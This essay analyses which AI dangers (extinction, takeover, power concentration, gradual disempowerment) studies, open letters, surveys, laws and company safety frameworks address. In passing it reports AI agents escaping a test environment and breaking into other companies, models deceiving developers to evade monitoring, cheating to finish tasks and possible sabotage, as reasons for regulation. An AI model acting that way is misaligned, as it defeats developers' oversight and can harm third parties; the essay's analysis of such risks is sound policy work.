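AI can teach very well in the right conditions. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and most needed less time. The teachers had written full solutions for the tutor and instructed it to take students through them one step at a time.

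Learning seems to depend on who does the thinking. Students who had to work out the next step themselves kept up or did better, while people who could get the answer immediately learned less. This is encouraging for schools, which can choose a tutor that makes students think, but less so for somebody using an ordinary chatbot alone at home, who has to choose the harder option every time.

All these experiments were short. The Harvard students took their test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show what they remembered a year later. The Turkish exam also doesn't show that a student who relied on a chatbot at 16 will be bad at maths at 30.

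### From individuals to a society

These results, including the rarity of severe cases, do not show whether society is becoming dependent on AI, partly because the Claude study measured disempowerment instead. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if they believe false things or act against their own values. They explicitly exclude the loss of a skill unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation.

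Almost all the conversations of the woman born in 2060 would therefore score "none" in their study, because the AI systems tell her the truth, help her work out what she wants and never write her love letters for her. Yet she would still be unable to overrule the machines that run her country. The first filter also removed purely technical work. That made sense for a study of personal advice, but people hand over some of the largest tasks in technical work, and that kind of delegation matters most for the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

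Studies of skill are more relevant, but losing skills may affect society differently from individuals. Most people cannot perform a colonoscopy, and society manages because a few thousand can. If half of those doctors came to rely on AI, the others could cover for them when the AI failed and retrain them afterwards. But any one clinic can safely let its doctors lose their skills because it can hire from another clinic. If every clinic does this, there will eventually be no skilled doctors left to hire.

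Competition can also make a society dependent without anybody losing a skill. A researcher who tested Anna's planners on the day they left her delivery firm would have found them as good at planning as ever, yet competition kept Anna from taking the work back.

Research on earlier technologies is another reason for caution. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the evidence on AI against this large body of work, most of which supports the opposite conclusion. People kept doing mathematics after pocket calculators arrived, for example, although AI may take over more of the thinking than calculators did.

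The studies support some steps of the argument for gradual disempowerment. People hand over personal decisions without being pushed, and they tend to like the result at the time. They can also learn less when a machine does the thinking, even within a single afternoon. One would expect to see all of this at the start of a slide into dependence, but also if people were using a convenient tool a bit carelessly.

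### Convenience or dependence

Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tried an AI system for colonoscopy for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The hospital did not continue with the system, and its doctors were able to go on working without AI.

Dependence begins when people can't regain the skills they lost while using AI, and a single test of their skills doesn't reveal it. Imagine two hospitals where the AI fails on the same day, and a test that week shows that the detection rate has dropped from 36% to 26% in both. In the first, the doctors get back into practice and reach 32% within two months. In the second, the rate is still 26% two years later, because the doctors who could have taught the others have retired.

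To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure several things over a longer period:

| What to measure | A convenience | A dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work in the months after the AI is switched off | It falls and then recovers | It stays low |
| Newcomers who can learn the work without AI | Enough to replace those who retire | Too few, or nobody is left to teach them |
| What people lose by stopping | Some time or comfort | Their customers, their income or care they need |
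| Who can change or replace the system | The people who rely on it | Only its owner, or nobody |

The Norwegian trial is a good model for the first of these, because it continued after the AI was withdrawn. Researchers could run a similar trial with chatbots by asking heavy users to do without one for a month, with other support for anyone in a crisis, and recording who copes and who finds other people to talk to. Governments that want rules on emotional dependence would learn more from such a trial than from counting worrying messages.

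The last two rows are harder to test because they depend on markets, contracts and laws as well as on people's abilities. Even if a country's nurses, programmers and officials all passed a skills test, the country might still be unable to change course because one company runs the systems they all use. The most direct test would be a drill in which a ministry switched off its AI systems for a week, or told them to carry out a policy they had advised against, and recorded what happened.

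## Public statements and surveys

Most people are more likely to hear about the dangers of AI from a public warning signed by famous people than from a paper on gradual disempowerment or a trial of AI in colonoscopy. The danger its writers choose to name affects which remedies come to mind. Readers who hear that AI could kill everyone may think of weapons treaties and laboratory safety, but probably not of taxes, elections or who owns the machines.

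### Three warnings

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) is a single sentence about extinction. The Future of Life Institute launched the longer *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

| | Danger named | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction | AI scientists, heads of AI companies, other academics and public figures | That reducing the risk be "a global priority" |
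| October 2025 | A list that runs from economic obsolescence to extinction | Scientists, religious leaders, politicians, celebrities and the general public | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| July 2026 | AI that improves too fast for people to understand or control | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development |

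The Center for AI Safety kept the 2023 statement short because people found it hard to raise the most severe risks in public, and the center wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. The signatories included Hinton, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They did not explain how extinction would happen or ask for any particular law. They compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which kill people quickly and are nothing like what happened to the woman born in 2060.

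People could sign the statement without believing that sudden extinction is the main danger. Kasirzadeh signed it, and a year later she published her account of a slow collapse.

According to Gizmodo, the introduction to the 2025 statement lists dangers ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", through losses of freedom and dignity, to "potential human extinction". Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 of them.

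A statement that lists more dangers gives more people a reason to sign. Hardin (2026) quotes some signatories' reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell wanted safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies want AI to imitate people, groom children and make money from advertising.

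All of them supported a ban on superintelligence, which addresses some of the dangers better than others. It might prevent a takeover, but it would not have helped Anna's planners. The ban would stay in place until there was a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The society of the woman born in 2060 could meet both conditions. Scientists might correctly judge that a company could control its superintelligence, and voters might be delighted with what it offered them.

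In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published another declaration, this time about companies that replace people in more and more roles and concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions". This concern is much closer to the fear of comfortable dependence.

#### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The employees who wrote it said that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

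In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count of the letter's signatures from the day of publication. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company. Amodei signed, and so did Dean Ball, who objects to a future run by machines even if the machines are kind.

The letter mentions neither extinction nor disempowerment. Mowshowitz thinks this was deliberate and wise, since it let people sign without agreeing on what they feared. Soares complained that readers would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack companies, while some signatories would mean machines that replace humanity.

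The signatories' comments support his point that they had different things in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Dawn Song of Meta worried about large-scale cyberattacks, and Laura Weidinger of Google about whether the technology would serve the public interest.

The letter's vague wording also lets politicians decide what the warning is about. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, backed the letter and called for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, none of which the employees had mentioned. Tools for slowing AI down could help against nearly any danger in this debate by giving people more time, but the letter does not help anyone decide how to use it.

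### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. *Big bang, low bar* reports that a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same complaint. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of the people who warn about extinction also invest heavily in AI companies.

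A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that both sides of this argument pay too little attention to poorer countries, and mentions misinformation that spread in Kenya before chatbots existed.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the critics' reasoning step by step. Talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

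- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy and argue that they should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Politicians write laws for AI systems that do not exist yet.

According to the argument, existing harms get less attention than they should if these effects occur. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first two effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and made people worry. Even if the warnings had attracted some of the money, part of it could fund work on present harms. Executives signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics and campaigners with nothing to sell.

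This shows that the critics have not proved their case, but they may still be right. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The paper also illustrates a narrower form of the problem. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers count unrecoverable dystopias as existential catastrophes, but they use "existential risk" primarily for extinction because most public discussion does. This leaves permanent dependence out of the discussion, even though it is also a danger from future AI.

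#### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

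The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change when first measured | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
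| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 is what the critics would predict. It just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would seem to succeed by luck alone:

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

The effect also disappeared in the third and largest experiment. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that frightening headlines make individual readers care less about bias or misinformation. In the first experiment, the headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harms.

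People can worry more about many risks at once, but newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiment, which leaves open whether talk of extinction affects what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

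There is much less evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarming news coverage of AI often includes existential themes, but that does not show that editors dropped other stories to make room. To find out, researchers could count stories and grants on each topic before and after an event such as the 2023 statement. They would also need a comparison, because interest in every kind of AI risk grew after ChatGPT came out.

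The experiment also compared existential threats with present harms, not extinction with dependence. Readers who have just learned that AI might kill everyone could become less interested in who will own the machines, but the experiment included no question about that.

### The summit survey

People who work on these dangers full time have also said which ones they think need more attention. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to this.

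In one question, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Because the question combines two outcomes, the answers don't reveal how likely people think extinction is. Consider three people who all answer 25%:

| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Answer to the survey |
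|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 23% | 2% | 25% |
| Second person | 12% | 13% | 25% |
| Third person | 2% | 23% | 25% |

The first would probably agree with much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the third would be more interested in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but in the survey they seem to agree. Ruth and Marek both put extinction at 5% and permanent dependence at 30%, so both would have answered 35%, although they disagree about which is the greater danger.

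The comments show that people also interpreted disempowerment differently. One commenter put the chance of extinction below 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. A third asked how much control most people have over their own lives even today. Some of the spread in the answers may therefore come from different definitions rather than different expectations.

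Respondents also said whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort, and the average was +0.78. For takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14, a slight preference for less effort. That preference came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

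These answers are about extra work, the last of the four senses of "main danger". One respondent said that all the problems deserved much more support and that the scores mainly reflected which seemed most neglected.

#### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, thought the results reflected the choice of guests more than the views of the field. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain cluster of views. The organisers had then recommended essays in which prominent members of the group called for more work on human takeover. When the guests agreed in a survey, the organisers presented this as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers". Kulveit guessed that the guests represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

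He also thought the question about effort was confusing. Some people might have assumed that total effort was fixed, so more work on one problem meant less on another, while others might have asked for more of everything. If so, −0.14 is too close to zero to mean much.

One of the organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group, but thought the essays had less influence than Kulveit suggested. Soon after the essays went online, the organisers began ranking them by the guests' own votes. Many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays, although the organiser didn't have full data on this.

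Another commenter listed groups that the summit's outlook leaves out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers and people who study how societies of AI systems behave. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. People who doubt that AGI is near, or who work on present harms, are even less likely to go to such a meeting.

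The way respondents were chosen affects the 25% figure more than the preference for work on human takeover. A survey can detect a change in views even in a hand-picked group, but this one had no earlier round for comparison. Kulveit also has no obvious reason to defend the older focus on misaligned takeover, since he argues in his own paper that people could lose power without such a takeover.

### Why some longtermists moved away from extinction

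Hutchinson believes there has been such a change among longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the very distant future. Ten years ago, she wrote in May 2026, they mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. Now they talk much more about extreme power concentration. She suggests three good reasons for this:

- Alignment looks more promising than it did. AI models understand requests well, and when they misbehave, the motive is often easy to understand, such as cheating to finish a task.
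- AI has improved steadily and fairly fast. If it had become superintelligent within days, nobody would have had time to plan how to use it to gain power. At the present speed, ambitious people have time to make such plans, but governments may not have time to stop them.
- American government is in a worse state than she would have expected. She thinks the federal government is unusually hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

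She also mentions influences that could change people's minds without giving them a good reason. Events at OpenAI made some people's desire for power more vivid, and American politics became more divided. More of the public also finds power concentration plausible than extinction, so anyone who wants allies has an incentive to emphasise it, perhaps without noticing.

Her main doubt is that almost everything people do now will eventually stop mattering. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. Extinction is an exception because it is permanent. She admits that AGI could change this, for example by letting a dictator live forever, but new technology has also overturned many regimes. She ends up giving somewhat more priority than before to dangers that wouldn't kill everyone, and worries that she is partly following the fashion.

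Several readers questioned the contrast. Ben Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction now has an enormous long-term effect only if the risk later falls to almost nothing. Suppose humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every future century. Somebody who saved it today would gain it, on average, about

1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

more centuries, which is a long time but nowhere near the trillions of years that longtermists have in mind. The usual answer is that people will spread to other planets, where no single disaster can reach them all. But that might also make their laws and rulers permanent, and then a bad government could last as long as the species.

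Tobias Häberli agreed that the focus had shifted in the past two years, but he remembered more discussion of positive visions a decade ago and thought the focus on extinction two or three years ago was the exception.

#### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill, who expects humanity to survive most forms of disempowerment, replied to Hutchinson that AI safety is mainly about who will guide the future. He argued that even if AI took power, it would still spread to other stars. He saw a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 would prevent all life from Earth, including its machines, from ever spreading to other stars. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that something in the same period would make a real difference to how good the long-term future is.

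The comparison is less reassuring about extinction than it seems, because a future in which AI kills everyone and then fills the galaxy would count as a success for life from Earth. The two percentages also measure different things, since an event can affect the value of the future without destroying much of it.

His second point was about resources. He estimated that people in effective altruism and AI safety put ten to a hundred times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled power concentration. If so, power concentration gets between 1% and 9% of the combined total:

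1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%

1 ÷ 11 ≈ 9%

A shift towards it could then be a correction, even for someone who thinks misaligned AI is the more serious problem. Suppose that misaligned AI is three times as serious but gets ten times as much money, and that an extra pound does less good the more money a problem already has. In the simplest version, where the good it does is the seriousness of the problem divided by the money already spent on it, a pound for preventing power concentration achieves

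(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (3 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.3

times as much.

The ratio is MacAskill's own rough guess. It is some evidence that one danger from advanced AI has crowded out another, but the critics who complain of distraction are mostly concerned about present harms.

MacAskill had run a smaller survey at the same February summit, in which he asked people where they would send a very capable person who could work on anything. The 16 who answered put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. The effect of AI on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Kulveit's objection also applies to this survey. Both surveys measured where respondents would add effort, not which danger they thought was greatest.

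Other people in the movement think both dangers get too much attention. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, argues that human survival and human control matter less than people assume, because humans might spread factory farming or mistreat digital minds. On this view, it is still reasonable to fear that a few people will seize power, but fearing that humanity will lose control to AI requires a separate argument that humans would do better than AI. One reader replied that he was happy to be biased towards humans.

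### What the general public fears

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans when it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Hardin reports that only 5% supported the current unregulated development of AI, while 73% wanted robust regulation. Of those polled, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't quite support this, because the 95% are everyone who did not choose the status quo, which could include people who had no opinion. The 64% figure is a better guide to what people think about superintelligence, although a campaigning organisation commissioned the poll and people may answer differently if the wording changes.

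None of these figures shows which danger people fear most, because someone who expects to lose their job to AI and someone who expects AI to kill their children would both ask for regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi asked about particular dangers in experiments conducted in 2024. Participants considered ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing, and reading about threats to humanity's existence just beforehand hardly changed this. They rated existential risks clearly lower than immediate ones, both for whether AI could cause them and for how likely they were. The participants came from an online panel that the researchers had balanced for gender and political views, not from a random sample of the public.

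Participants also gave existential and immediate risks similar scores for how much they would matter. This is strange if they were thinking of everyone dying, but it may be because the scale ended at 10, which left little room to score anything higher than a serious harm.

The public's worries about job losses and misinformation may not show that people fear gradual disempowerment more than extinction, even though Kulveit and colleagues describe both worries as early steps toward disempowerment. Someone who is afraid of losing a job may mainly want an income. If a generous government paid one, that person might stop worrying, although Kulveit and colleagues would see that dependence as a danger. A poll could test this by describing a country where AI has made everyone comfortable and nobody can overrule the AI, and asking people whether they would want to live there.

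## Which dangers laws and company policies cover

Lawmakers have to define the harms a law covers so that companies know what to do. California, New York and the European Union have done this for the most advanced AI models, and the leading AI companies have written their own definitions. Nearly all of these definitions cover AI that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. They barely cover the danger that a society slowly loses the ability to overrule its AI systems.

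### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by size and by type. The model must be able to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident it must also do one of these things:

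- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the types of incident as alternatives, but the statute requires both the size and one of the types. A model that escaped and did no harm would meet the definition only if the escape could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

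The law applies to developers before a disaster happens. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count as an incident even if no one has been hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

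The law therefore covers the early stages of an AI takeover fairly well. It has no separate category for extinction, so a developer has the same duties whether its model might kill 60 people or everyone.

The original RAISE bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that term and relies on disclosure and reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident,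 and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the original bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". States have little power to regulate the federal government anyway, but the exclusion leaves out one of the most obvious routes to power concentration, in which a government uses AI to entrench itself legally. New York does require large private developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, which would help people see who controls the AI but doesn't limit how much anyone may control.

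### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Companies can sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they meet these duties. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

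Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on the code's examples, which include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from "concentration of power". This requirement goes well beyond the American laws. But a company only has to consider these examples, and it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risks of these kinds.

The Center for Democracy and Technology and other civil-society groups objected to a similar arrangement in the code's third draft. They warned in a joint letter that independent assessors would examine only the risks that companies had chosen to identify (CDT, 2025). In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, Hugging Face raised a related concern that putting so much effort into the named categories could leave too few resources for risks with better evidence.

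The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to fit into that definition. Anna can shut down the AI that plans her deliveries whenever she likes, but she doesn't because her customers would leave. The code does list harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a sign of systemic risk, and permanent disempowerment would be irreversible. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and firms like Anna's might manage with cheaper, less advanced ones.

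### What the companies promise

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why the lists of dangers are so similar.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says that it deals with the narrower legal definitions in separate documents. The policy has four thresholds:

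- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that could, if they pursued such a goal, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or the global balance of power.

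At the last threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have controls strong enough to stop their own staff, "up to and including the company’s CEO", from misusing their models. No other document described here has such a direct safeguard against a developer who wants to seize power. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Yet a year earlier, in May 2025, it had amended its main security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

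Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a much higher bar than California's. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include that it is measurable and that its harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Permanent disempowerment would be impossible to remedy by definition, but nobody yet has a good way to measure it.

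The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. It also covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

The table shows which dangers create a duty under the laws, or a commitment under the code and the company frameworks.

| | California and New York | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
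|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, through self-improvement | Yes |
| Misuse that kills many people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power concentration | No | Companies must consider it | In part, through automated research and insiders | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Only if a company identifies it | No | No | No |
| Personal dependence | No | Companies must consider mental health | No, left to other policies | No | Only large-scale manipulation |

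A "no" means that the danger has no category of its own. A coup that used an AI-designed virus, for example, would still count as misuse. The EU code also requires a signatory to report within 15 days of learning that its model led to serious harm to a person's mental health, a rule that could apply to one dependent user.

### Why a slow loss of influence triggers no duty

#### Example: ten thousand firms like Anna's

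Suppose that 10,000 firms follow Anna's example, and each replaces 20 planners who earned $40,000 a year. Before they find other work, the planners lose

10,000 × 20 × $40,000 = $8 billion

a year, eight times the amount in California's definition. Yet this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The loss comes from 10,000 separate decisions, so there is no single incident. Nobody built a weapon or committed a crime, and no AI system evaded anyone's control. Lost wages would probably not count as damage to property either.

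It would also be hard to decide who was responsible. The firms may have bought their systems from several developers, and each developer could say that the planners would have lost their jobs even without its system. The original RAISE bill was cautious about assigning responsibility even when people die. If somebody used a model to cause harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's action was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could foresee that Anna would replace her planners, since that is why she bought the system, but her decision was legal and her customers were better off.

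#### The case for starting with provable harms

Lawmakers have good reason to begin with harms that people can prove and attribute. A court can count the victims of a cyberattack and examine how the attacker used a model, but it would struggle to determine how much influence humanity lost because of one company's product. A law that punished such a loss might apply to any labour-saving software. Its vagueness would also give officials wide discretion over which companies to punish, which could itself concentrate power.

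California's legislators defended a narrow law in their findings, saying they wanted targeted rules that balanced AI's benefits against "material risks" and spared smaller companies. They accepted that more legislation might be necessary later. Amodei follows the same reasoning when he proposes starting with disclosure and adding stricter rules as the evidence grows. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists TechNet, a technology industry group, among those that opposed even this narrow bill unless legislators amended it.

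The difficulty of proof is a better argument against penalties than against reporting. SB 53's sponsors justified it partly as a way to collect evidence about AI that the public did not have. For the same reason, legislators could require large firms and ministries to report how many major decisions AI systems make for them and whether staff could take the work back. These are close to the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues want. Regulators in other fields already act on such indicators. Competition authorities, for example, can block a merger because of the market share it would create, before any customer has paid a higher price.

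To keep California's law up to date with the technology, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the review does not have to consider the definition of "catastrophic risk". If evidence of gradual disempowerment grew, the review could lead to changes in which companies the law covers, but legislators would have to act separately to change which harms it covers.

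### Rules on personal dependence

Legislators have dealt with dependence mainly through separate laws on chatbots that act as friends or partners. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes state bills on companion chatbots as a line of legislation parallel to bills on frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York enacted chatbot rules in 2025, the same year it passed the RAISE Act.

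California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires a similar procedure for suicidal users, and regular reminders to users of any age that they are not talking to a person.

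China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. A draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 banned companies from designing a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. The draft also required companies to watch for signs of dependence, remind users to stop after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave.

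These rules show that lawmakers can regulate dependence without waiting for a mass-casualty event. A reminder to take a break every two or three hours is easy to check for, but it is only a rough substitute for what matters, which is whether a user can manage without the chatbot. Severe cases also seem rare, at least in the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied. The rules concern a person's attachment to a chatbot, and Anna had no emotional attachment to her planning system, so a reminder to take a break would not have helped her get her customers back.

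The Chinese approach to protecting people from chatbots could leave them more exposed to the state. To notice that someone is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor the person's emotions and habits, and a government could demand that information.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses "risks to human autonomy" separately from loss of control. It describes early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. It also says that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness and less social contact. The report gives governments a reason to treat autonomy as a safety issue, but it creates no duties. It mainly discusses whether individuals can make informed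 choices and act on them, which the woman born in 2060 could do in nearly every part of her life except politics.

### Slowing AI development

More time would help both with the uncontrolled superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear and with the human power grabs that Hutchinson discusses. It would give researchers longer to work on alignment and legislators longer to write rules for obedient robot armies.

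Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound if its rivals would continue. The first version of its policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current version commits it to delay in more limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, or until it lost its lead.

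Such a delay would make a takeover less likely. But during that time only one company would have such a model, and it would matter a great deal whether anyone could stop its leaders from misusing it.

Slowing AI development does less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can continue with existing AI systems unless people use the extra time to change the incentives.

### Central control or wide distribution

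The sharpest conflict is over how many groups should have the most powerful AI. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls like those on nuclear weapons. The international agreement drafted by supporters of a halt would also require strong central authority, since one secret project could defeat its purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued more generally that if technology ever lets a small group destroy civilisation easily, stopping every such group might require extensive surveillance and effective global governance. He recognised that these powers could also make tyranny worse.

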